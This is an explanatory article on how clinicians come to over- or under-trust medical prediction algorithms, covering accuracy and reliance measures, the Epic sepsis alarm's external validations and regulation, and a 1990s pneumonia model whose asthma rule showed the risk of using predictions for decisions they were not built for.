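# Why clinicians trust medical algorithms too much or too little

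## What it means to trust a medical algorithm the right amount

A medical algorithm is an explicit procedure that turns data about a patient into a prediction or a recommendation. Some are point scores that a doctor can add up at the bedside, for instance to judge how likely chest pain is to come from the heart. Others run inside a hospital's record system and raise an alarm when a patient seems to be deteriorating, and others mark suspicious areas on a mammogram. Doctors can also type a case into a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, and get back a list of possible diagnoses.

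A clinician usually makes the decision, so the benefit to the patient depends on how the clinician responds as well as on the algorithm. Trust can go wrong in three ways. The model may predict poorly in this hospital. It may accurately predict something other than what the clinician needs to know to make the decision. Or the prediction may be sound and relevant, but the clinician may follow it in the wrong cases. A hospital needs different evidence to detect each problem.

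### Accuracy

ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, can illustrate most of the standard measures. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients seen between 1999 and 2012. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) evaluate it in 894 later patients, 434 of whom had cancer. This is an external validation, a test on patients from places or periods other than those that supplied the original data. Internal validation, which uses the original population, can show that a result is reproducible, as Mansmann and Ön (2025) explain in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, but external validation is needed to test whether the model works in other places or periods.

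Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the disease above those who do not. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve). For a cancer model, this is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with cancer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91.

A model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed rates. If it gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20% of them should turn out to have the disease. ADNEX did less well on calibration, with 23% more cancers than it predicted. A model can rank patients well and still get the size of the risk wrong. If someone divided every ADNEX estimate by 100, the AUC would stay at 0.91, but a woman who almost certainly had cancer would appear to have a risk below 1%.

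Errors in predicted risk change who gets treated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year heart risk, QRISK2-2011 (AUC 0.771) and NICE Framingham (AUC 0.776). At the traditional treatment threshold of 20% risk, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while NICE Framingham, which overestimated risk, would select 206. Choosing by AUC alone would have meant picking the worse model for deciding whom to treat.

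Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts or positive results that are correct. With a cut-off at 10% risk, ADNEX flagged 578 patients, of whom 414 had cancer, so its PPV was 72%. PPV depends heavily on how common the disease is. If a clinic where only 5% of tumours are malignant used the same model, and it still caught 95% of the cancers and wrongly flagged 36% of the benign tumours, the PPV would drop to about 12%, or one correct flag in eight.

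A model's performance elsewhere should therefore be checked, but developers often have not done so. The 2026 review *Before Sepsis Strikes*, on predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and related complications after abdominal surgery, found a strict independent evaluation of the main model in only 15 of 45 studies. One model in that review fell from an AUC of 0.78 where it was developed to 0.60 elsewhere. Models already in clinical use are not much better documented. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) identified 56 of them and found external validation for 27% and a calibration check for 32%. Many hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, a sepsis alarm, before outside researchers found it inaccurate.

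### Fit with the decision

Good statistics do not settle whether anyone should use a model. A 10% cut-off for ovarian surgery means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer that gets the right one. Net benefit is a measure that builds this trade-off in. It takes the share of patients whom the model correctly flags and subtracts the share whom it wrongly flags, each false alarm counting one-ninth as much:

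414/894 − (164/894 × 1/9) = 0.44

The model should be compared with what surgeons could do without it. Giving all 894 patients advanced surgery has a net benefit of 434/894 − (460/894 × 1/9), which is 0.43. At this cut-off, a model with an AUC of 0.91 adds rather little to that. Its advantage is larger for a surgeon who minds unnecessary surgery more.

A deeper problem arises when the treatment being considered changes the risk being predicted. Many models estimate risk under usual care, meaning the chance of an outcome given the treatments that similar patients received in the past. A doctor deciding whether to treat needs a prediction under intervention, which estimates what would happen to this patient with and without the treatment. A patient's risk under usual care may be low because similar patients were treated.

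Adding treatment to the model as one more input does not solve this. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of PREDICT, a New Zealand model of five-year cardiovascular risk. For a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes blood-pressure medication, the model gives a risk of 11%. If the entry for medication is changed to "no", the risk falls to 8%. It would be wrong to infer that she should stop taking the medication. Doctors probably prescribed it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk by itself and which the model did not include. Both percentages may be correct for the groups they describe, but they can't be used to predict what would happen if the woman stopped. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018) gives another example: a past stay in hospital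 predicts death, but nobody concludes that keeping people out of hospital would save lives.

External validation does not catch this mistake, because the patients in the test also received usual care. *From algorithms to action* (2022), a comment on cancer treatment, points out that a model can pass its validation studies and still harm patients once doctors base treatment on it. Predicting what would happen under a given treatment requires data from randomised trials, or statistical methods that try to separate the treatment's effect from doctors' reasons for giving it.

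The most direct evidence comes from an impact study, which tests whether using a model improves decisions or patients' outcomes. The best design is a randomised trial. For example, a hospital might switch on a sepsis alarm in half of its wards, chosen at random, and compare deaths between the two groups. Impact studies can be scarce even when many models exist. *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer*, a 2026 review, counted 77 models in 106 studies over three decades and found no impact studies.

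### Trust and reliance

An impact study also captures the clinician's behaviour, which measures of the model alone cannot. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that later work still builds on, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on the recommendation. The two often go together, but a doctor may trust a program and have no time to open it, or doubt it and follow it because the hospital's protocol requires it. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of 22 studies, that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on advice appropriately.

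Calibrated trust matches how reliable the algorithm is for this task and this patient. It differs from the calibration of a model, which concerns only the model's probabilities. A doctor who knows that a risk score runs high and discounts it accordingly has calibrated trust in a poorly calibrated model. Trust can also be poorly calibrated when the model is well calibrated, for example if a doctor takes its every output as a certainty.

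Trust can also be about right on average and still be of little use. Lee and See add the idea of resolution, which is how much trust changes when a system's capability changes. If a radiologist trusts a program equally on the scans it reads well and the scans it reads badly, the resolution is poor, whatever the average. They also consider how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system or a particular moment. Clinicians do seem to vary their stance in this way. *Recalibrating AI in clinical decision-making* (2026), which draws on 29 interviews, describes clinicians moving between five ways of using AI, from withdrawal to routine use, as the risk and the situation changed.

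In terms of behaviour, clinicians over-rely on an algorithm when they follow its wrong advice even though their own judgement would have been right. They under-rely on it when they reject its correct advice in favour of their own wrong judgement.

### A hundred cases

Imagine 100 patients. The doctor alone would diagnose 70 correctly and the algorithm 80. Both are right in 60 cases, only the doctor in 10, only the algorithm in 20, and neither in the remaining 10. The doctor's use of the advice makes a difference only in the 30 cases where exactly one of them is right. (In the last 10, choosing between two wrong answers gains nothing.)

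| How the doctor uses the advice | Correct | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows it | 70 | 0 | 20 |
| Follows it in a random half of disagreements | 75 | 5 | 10 |
| Always follows it | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Follows it exactly when it is right | 90 | 0 | 0 |

The doctor who follows the algorithm in a random half of their disagreements gets the 60 shared successes, half of the 10 cases only the doctor gets right and half of the 20 only the algorithm gets right, which makes 75 on average. Following it in a random share *p* of the disagreements gives an average of 70 + 10*p* correct diagnoses. Trusting the algorithm more or less, without any sense of when it is right, can therefore only move the average between 70 and 80.

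In the last row of the table, the doctor follows the algorithm in 20 of the 30 cases, but a doctor could follow it that often and score far lower. If the doctor picks the 20 cases at random, the expected score is about 77. If the doctor follows the algorithm in all 10 cases where it is wrong and in only 10 of the 20 where it is right, the score is 70, no better than ignoring it. The overall level of trust is the same each time, so telling good advice from bad matters more than how much the doctor trusts the algorithm overall.

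Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give this a formal basis. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree, and split the shortfall from the best achievable result into two losses. Take the doctor who follows at random half the time and ends 15 cases short of 90. Someone who followed equally often, 15 times in 30, but chose the occasions perfectly would get 85. Five of the missing cases are thus due to following too seldom, and ten to following on the wrong occasions. (Guo and colleagues call the latter "discrimination loss", which has nothing to do with the AUC.)

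The score of 90 is the maximum, and reaching it requires some clue to who is right, such as a blurred image or a fact about the patient that the algorithm lacks. The ideal decision-maker in the framework of Guo and colleagues has only the information at hand, so it may score lower. With no clue, the best policy in this example is to follow the algorithm every time, which produces 10 cases of over-reliance. A count of over-reliance alone therefore does not show that a doctor behaved unreasonably.

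Counting both kinds of success is more informative. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023) proposes measuring how often people correctly override wrong advice and how often they follow correct advice. A doctor who always follows the advice scores 0% on overriding and 100% on following, while one who follows it at random half the time scores 50% on each.

### Misuse and disuse

Researchers on aviation and industrial control met these problems long before hospitals did. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which includes failing to monitor it, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Designers and managers abuse automation when they automate a task without due regard for the people who must work with the result. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose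 crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, and disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

Recent medical work uses the terms "misuse" and "disuse" more narrowly. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) say misuse occurs when a doctor abandons a correct initial diagnosis for the machine's wrong one, and disuse when a doctor keeps a wrong initial diagnosis despite correct advice. These match over-reliance and under-reliance as defined above, and they can be counted only if the doctor commits to an opinion before seeing the advice. But a tally of right and wrong diagnoses would miss part of what Lee and See call misuse, which includes relying on automation in ways that violate the assumptions behind it. For example, a doctor might use a sound risk score for a treatment decision it cannot support.

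Summary scores need careful reading too. The "appropriate reliance" score of Cabitza and colleagues is the share of all cases that count as successes. When doctor and machine agree from the start, a case counts as a success only if the doctor's confidence moves the right way. In the example above, a doctor who chose correctly in all 30 disagreements but whose confidence never moved would score 30%. Cabitza and colleagues suggest reading any score below 30% as poor. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) objects more broadly that measures of trust and reliance leave out other kinds of value AI can have for clinicians.

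Researchers commonly attribute too much trust to automation bias and too little to algorithm aversion. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without weighing the evidence against it, and experimenters have tested for it in radiologists reading mammograms. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm that is at least as accurate, either because the advice comes from an algorithm or because people have seen the algorithm err. Experiments on specialists who receive advice labelled as AI provide evidence about this aversion.

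Observed behaviour does not always show which tendency is at work, or whether either is. According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often arise because designers ignore how rare the condition is when they set the alarm's threshold. Such an alarm has a low PPV. A nurse who has learned that seven in eight alarms are false may silence a true one and miss a sick patient. This is under-reliance, but a dislike of algorithms would be an odd explanation for it.

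## The Epic sepsis alarm, widely adopted and then found inaccurate

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in an American hospital has it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of adult hospitalisations for sepsis in the United States at 1.7 million a year, and cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. Doctors can start antibiotics and fluids quickly once they suspect sepsis, but its signs overlap with those of many other illnesses. The physician Karandeep Singh says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that while sepsis is unfolding, "it's often unclear whether a patient has sepsis or not".

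An alarm that gave a few hours' warning of sepsis could save lives. US hospitals also had reason to want one because clinical guidelines recommend screening for sepsis and federal agencies judge hospitals partly on their sepsis rates.

More than half of US hospitals use electronic records from Epic Systems, which released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model, a penalised logistic regression, gives a weight to each of several items in the patient's record, such as age, laboratory results and medication, then adds up the weighted items and converts the sum into a score from 0 to 100. "Penalised" means that the fitting procedure keeps the weights small, which limits the effect of quirks in the original data. Epic built the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters at three healthcare organisations that it did not name.

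The software recalculated the score every 15 to 20 minutes and showed an alert once the score reached a threshold the hospital had chosen. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8. By 2021 the model had 170 customers, which together ran hundreds of hospitals.

### The Michigan validation

That year Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the university's own medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. Scores from before the onset of sepsis gave an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's internal documents and earlier reports. The model was also poorly calibrated.

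The researchers then examined a threshold of 6, which the hospital had adopted. The model would raise an alert in 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total. It would catch 843 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis and miss the other 1,709, or 67%. The PPV was 843/6,971, about 12%, so staff would have to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient.

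Many of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged were already getting treatment, and only 183 had not received antibiotics in good time. Those 183 were 7% of all patients with sepsis, not 7% of the patients whom clinicians had missed, as news reports said. Clinicians would have had to respond to 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment the alarm might have sped up.

A burden like this can lead to alert fatigue, in which clinicians start ignoring alerts because most are false or tell them nothing new. Earlier research suggested that a PPV of around 60% might reasonably balance useful warnings against fatigue, and the model's PPV was far lower. The Michigan team's figures give good reason to expect fatigue, but the team calculated the burden from stored scores and did not observe how doctors responded to the alerts.

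Epic rejected the conclusions. In a statement reported by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. It said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses should use a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

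The last point is fair, provided staff had acted on those alerts. The argument about thresholds is weaker. Michigan's threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases than the two-thirds already missed. The threshold also cannot explain an AUC of 0.63, because the AUC summarises performance across all thresholds.

Much of the gap between the two sets of figures came from different definitions of sepsis and its onset. Epic's developers had used cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). If a patient meets the clinical criteria at noon, the score rises at 5 p.m., and a doctor orders antibiotics at 6 p.m., the score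 is an hour early by Epic's definition but five hours late by Michigan's.

Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. This seems right, because an alarm would help most in the sepsis cases that clinicians miss, and a definition that depends on a clinician noticing sepsis is badly suited to finding them.

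### Predicting what the doctor already suspects

The first version also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics and blood cultures when they suspect a serious infection, so these orders are excellent predictors of sepsis but much less useful as a warning. For example, a doctor who suspects sepsis at 2:00 might order antibiotics, which raises the score and triggers an alert at 2:15 to consider sepsis. If the patient meets the formal criteria at 3:00, the alert counts as a success in a test on old records.

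Researchers call this label leakage, because the model's inputs contain information about the answer. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Jenna Wiens, who worked on a later Michigan study, suspects that some of the data the model uses "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

In that study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the suspicion on 77,582 hospitalisations. They evaluated the model three times, each time excluding more of the late predictions. The strictest evaluation included only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate measurement (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis).

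| Scores counted | AUC | PPV | Share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those also before the first such order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance. The AUC fell to 0.53 when the team removed scores recorded after a blood culture order, which is a strong sign that a doctor already suspects sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, the order came before the patient met the criteria.

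Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because early in a stay the record also contains less information of every kind. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, suggests that a good part of the problem was the difficulty of predicting sepsis so early. Either way, the alarm gave doctors no reliable information before they suspected sepsis themselves.

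Results from Houston were similar. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The alert interrupted doctors and nurses when they opened a patient's chart. It caught 15% of the cases it should have flagged in the six hours before onset, with a PPV of 7.6%. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after onset, and the median warning time was 0 minutes. The alert was live throughout the study, so it may have prompted some of the orders the researchers used to identify sepsis. The hospitals had switched the model on in December 2022, more than a year after the Michigan validation appeared.

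### The second version

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. It now predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a widely used clinical definition that requires both a suspected infection and signs of failing organs.

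*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the largest test so far, covers 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model. Some of the researchers had worked on the 2021 study. To compare the health systems, the team found the threshold at each one that gave a sensitivity of 60%, meaning that the model flagged 60% of the patients who went on to develop sepsis.

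| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV over the whole stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within four hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

The new version performed better than the first, which had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84 and PPVs between 7% and 14% when it ran silently on the same patients. The new version also depended less on what doctors already suspected. When Wong and colleagues measured performance against the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

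Yet most alerts remained false, and Michigan's figures show why. The specificity there was 0.83, which means that the model correctly left alone 83% of the patients without sepsis and wrongly flagged the other 17%. Of 10,000 patients, 410 would develop sepsis and 9,590 would not:

True alerts: 0.60 × 410 = 246

False alerts: 0.17 × 9,590 ≈ 1,630

PPV: 246 / (246 + 1,630) ≈ 13%

There are 23 times as many patients without sepsis as with it. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, had the best AUC but only the third-best PPV because sepsis was less than a third as common there as in Oregon.

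The range of thresholds matters as much to a hospital that wants to install the model. A score of 14 in Michigan was equivalent to a score of 37 at Emory, in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's threshold. Hospitals therefore cannot safely copy each other's thresholds. The sites with the sickest patients also had the lowest AUCs. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a similar pattern across nine hospitals, where the model's first version did worse when more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once.

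Even the PPV of 13% to 26% was calculated in a way that favors the model. The calculation counts each patient once, at the first alert, and treats the alert as correct if sepsis develops at any time during the rest of the stay. But the software produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse who sees an alert wants to know whether the patient is about to become septic. When Wong and colleagues judged every score separately and checked whether sepsis followed within four hours, the PPV was 2% to 4%.

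*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap in 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals in the Boston area. The AUC was 0.86 with one score per patient, but 0.62 when each prediction was judged separately, with 24 false alerts for every true one. These hospitals used Epic's model without local tuning, which may partly explain why the result was worse than at the four other systems.

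Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, and calculated that an eight-hour pause after each alert would greatly reduce the number of alerts. Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same pause and found that the AUC fell to 0.53. They explain that a false alarm early in the stay can silence the alarm just when the patient starts to deteriorate. Silencing may still be worthwhile if staff would otherwise ignore every alert, but a hospital would need to check how much accuracy it loses.

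The four-system study has limits that probably make the model look more accurate than it is. Doctors were receiving the alerts during the study, and Sepsis-3 as the researchers applied it requires a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompted a doctor to order both could therefore help a doubtful case meet the definition, although overall sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived. The study also left out patients who met the criteria within their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score for them. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Including them lowers the share of cases that the alarm could catch in advance from 60% to about 42%.

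The second version's measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues ran it silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals and judged its scores for 198,494 encounters by three established definitions. Depending on the definition, between 2,366 and 5,832 encounters involved sepsis, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC did not fall when they excluded scores from after cultures and antibiotics were ordered, but they had dated the onset of sepsis to those same events, so there were few such scores left to exclude. When they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75.

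Many hospitals have not moved to the better second version. Epic told Wong and colleagues that in August 2025 more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

### Why hospitals trusted it

Hospitals could switch on the model without buying another product or sending their data to another firm, because it came from the company that already supplied their record system. According to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a survey report from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, 71% of US hospitals used predictive models within their record systems in 2024, and 80% of those hospitals had models from the company that made the system. Among hospitals with the market-leading record system, 90% used predictive models, compared with 50% of other hospitals.

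Money may also have encouraged adoption. The health news outlet STAT found that Epic had paid hospitals up to $1 million to use its algorithms (Mind Matters, 2021).

Outsiders also had little information about the model's performance. The Michigan researchers complained of "an underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Epic replied that administrators could see the full formula and its inputs on their own systems, and that customers could find accuracy figures on its website for users, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. These descriptions can both be true, since customers could see the formula but researchers elsewhere could not compare published results. Nor can anyone tell from a formula alone how well a model will work on a given hospital's patients.

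To find out how well the model works on its own patients, a hospital has to test it on its own records, which takes skilled staff. They must decide how to define sepsis, establish when each case began, and match the scores to those times. The second version also needs tuning, for which Dutta and colleagues had to map the model's inputs to their own record system and then train it on about 250,000 earlier encounters. A large academic centre can do this, but a small hospital may have nobody who knows how. It was understandable for such a hospital to rely on the vendor's figures and the example of hundreds of other hospitals, though most of those may have been doing the same.

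Surveys suggest that testing has become more common, though they disagree on how common it is. A *Health Affairs* study of 2023 data, summarised by Healthcare Dive, found that 61% of hospitals that used predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to have run these tests. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that local testing was more common for models of inpatient risk, which include sepsis alarms, than for models used in billing or outpatient follow-up.

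ONC's figure for 2024 is higher, at 82%, but it includes hospitals that tested only a few of their models. The share that had tested all or most of them was 71%, up from 63% the year before. About half of the hospitals answered the survey, and their answers were self-reported. A hospital could truthfully say it had evaluated a sepsis model even if it had only calculated one AUC for whole stays, the kind of measure that made the model at the Boston hospitals look excellent.

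### What US regulators require

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that warns of a deadly illness only if the software counts as a medical device, so a hospital cannot assume that the FDA has checked it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software from being classed as a device if it meets four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information such as a patient's records, and it must support a health professional's decisions. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software.

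The last condition is hard to satisfy with an alarm. A nurse can look up the patient's blood pressure but would struggle to work out how a large set of decision trees combined it with dozens of other inputs, especially in an emergency. Time pressure also makes automation bias more likely.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on how it interprets the four conditions. The 2022 version had treated support for time-critical decisions as a reason for software to fail the third condition. The new version drops that wording, as National Law Review notes, and is more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation. But the FDA still lists time-critical alarms, such as sepsis alerts, among the functions that make software a device, according to the CITI Program, which trains research staff. The law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision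 Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the revision is not a fundamental shift towards deregulation.

The guidance indicates how the FDA interprets the law but is not binding. A full device review could establish that a model performs acceptably in the populations where the company tested it, but each hospital would still have to set its own threshold, because the right one differs between Michigan and Emory.

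### Alarms that changed treatment

Accuracy studies cannot show whether an alarm helps patients, and there is some evidence that even the first Epic model did. MetroHealth ran a randomised quality-improvement project in its emergency department, where staff saw the model's warnings for some patients and gave others usual care. Patients in the first group received antibiotics sooner and on average spent more days alive and out of hospital. The warnings went to pharmacists as well as to doctors and nurses, which may have mattered as much as the score. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not shorten the time to antibiotics. A mediocre model can apparently help if a department organises a quick response to its warnings, but one hospital's result is weak evidence about hundreds of others.

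The best-known contrast with the Epic alarm is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS. In a prospective study published in 2022, researchers followed 590,736 patients it monitored at five hospitals. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone gave antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours were less likely to die in hospital than the rest. The difference was 3.3 percentage points, a relative reduction of 18.7%, after adjustment for the patients' condition and the severity of their illness. They also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

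Unlike most studies of sepsis models, this one measured outcomes that matter to patients. But the researchers did not assign patients to a fast or slow response at random. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts sooner when the sepsis was obvious and easier to treat, or on wards with more staff, where patients would have done better anyway. Statistical adjustment can account for such differences only if the records capture them. TREWS had also flagged every patient in the comparison, so the study supports the view that a prompt response to a correct alert is beneficial, but it does not compare hospitals with and without the alarm. Because the comparison included only patients with sepsis, it also leaves out the time that staff spent on false alarms.

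Randomised evidence of that kind is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review of alarms for emergency care, found that only three of its 11 studies examined real-world outcomes, including the TREWS study. Only one of the three, a trial at a single hospital in Thailand, was randomised. In that trial, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when staff had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under standard care.

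## Two risk models used for decisions they were not built for

The first Epic sepsis model predicted poorly, but even a model that predicts well can lead to bad decisions if the decision depends on something other than what the model predicts. In one American project, researchers planned to use a model that predicted deaths in hospital to decide which patients could safely stay at home. In a second case, health systems used a forecast of medical spending to choose patients for extra care.

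### Pneumonia at home or in hospital

Pneumonia caused over 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987. Doctors can treat mild cases at home with oral antibiotics, which is usually more comfortable for the patient and much cheaper. In 1994, hospital treatment cost about $7,500 per case on average, and home treatment cost about $420 at most.

In the mid-1990s a group from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried to build a model that would identify which pneumonia patients could safely go home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 hospitals. The records contained 46 findings from early in each patient's stay, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and whether the patient had asthma, and showed whether the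 patient died in hospital.

The team built eight models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352, of whom about 11% died. One was a logistic regression, a weighted sum like the first Epic sepsis model. Another was a neural network, which passes the findings through layers of weighted sums and is very hard for a person to read. The researchers compared the models by counting deaths among the patients each one rated most likely to survive. Among the 30% that each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died.

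A third model was a set of rules a program extracted from the data. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that labels patients under 23 as low risk if their blood oxygen is above a certain level. The clinicians on the project wanted the death rate among patients labelled low risk to be no more than about 1%. One version of the rules achieved this, with 15 deaths among the 1,521 test patients it labelled low risk.

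The models predicted deaths in hospital well, but every patient in the data had been in hospital. To use the models to decide whom to send home, the team had to assume that patients very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. Cooper and colleagues stated this assumption openly. They explained that the ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but that such a trial would be unethical because it would probably send some severely ill people home.

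### The asthma rule

One of the extracted rules showed that the assumption was unsafe. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the program had found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others with pneumonia. This seemed absurd, since asthma makes it harder to breathe even without an infection. It happened because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average.

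Some invented numbers show how an accurate prediction could have led to a dangerous decision to treat patients at home. Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if treated at home, and intensive care reduces this to 5%. Hospitals send nearly all of them to intensive care, so the records show a death rate of 5%, and a model fitted to the records will predict 5%. That prediction is correct for patients who get the same care, since about 50 of the next 1,000 will die. A test at a different hospital would confirm the figure if doctors there also sent patients with asthma to intensive care.

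Suppose a hospital adopts the model and sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 6%. Patients with asthma, whose predicted risk is 5%, go home without the intensive care that had kept their risk low, and about 200 of the next 1,000 die. The prediction was correct only while doctors treated these patients as high-risk.

The real figures are unknown. The 1997 paper does not report the asthma rule, and Caruana and colleagues do not say how many patients with asthma went to intensive care or how any of them fared at home. Their explanation makes medical sense, but it dates from two decades later, and only Caruana among them co-wrote the 1997 paper. In any case, the team noticed the problem before trying any model on patients.

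### Choosing the readable model

The neural networks were the most accurate models and strong candidates for a clinical trial. But if the rule program had found the asthma pattern, the networks had almost certainly learned it too. The team could have corrected for asthma, for example by removing it from the inputs or by retraining the networks without those patients. But the researchers worried because they could not see what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive treatment, for example, the networks might recommend sending them home as well.

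The team therefore decided to use only models that people could read, and chose logistic regression. It too had a weight that made asthma lower the predicted risk, but anyone could see the weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

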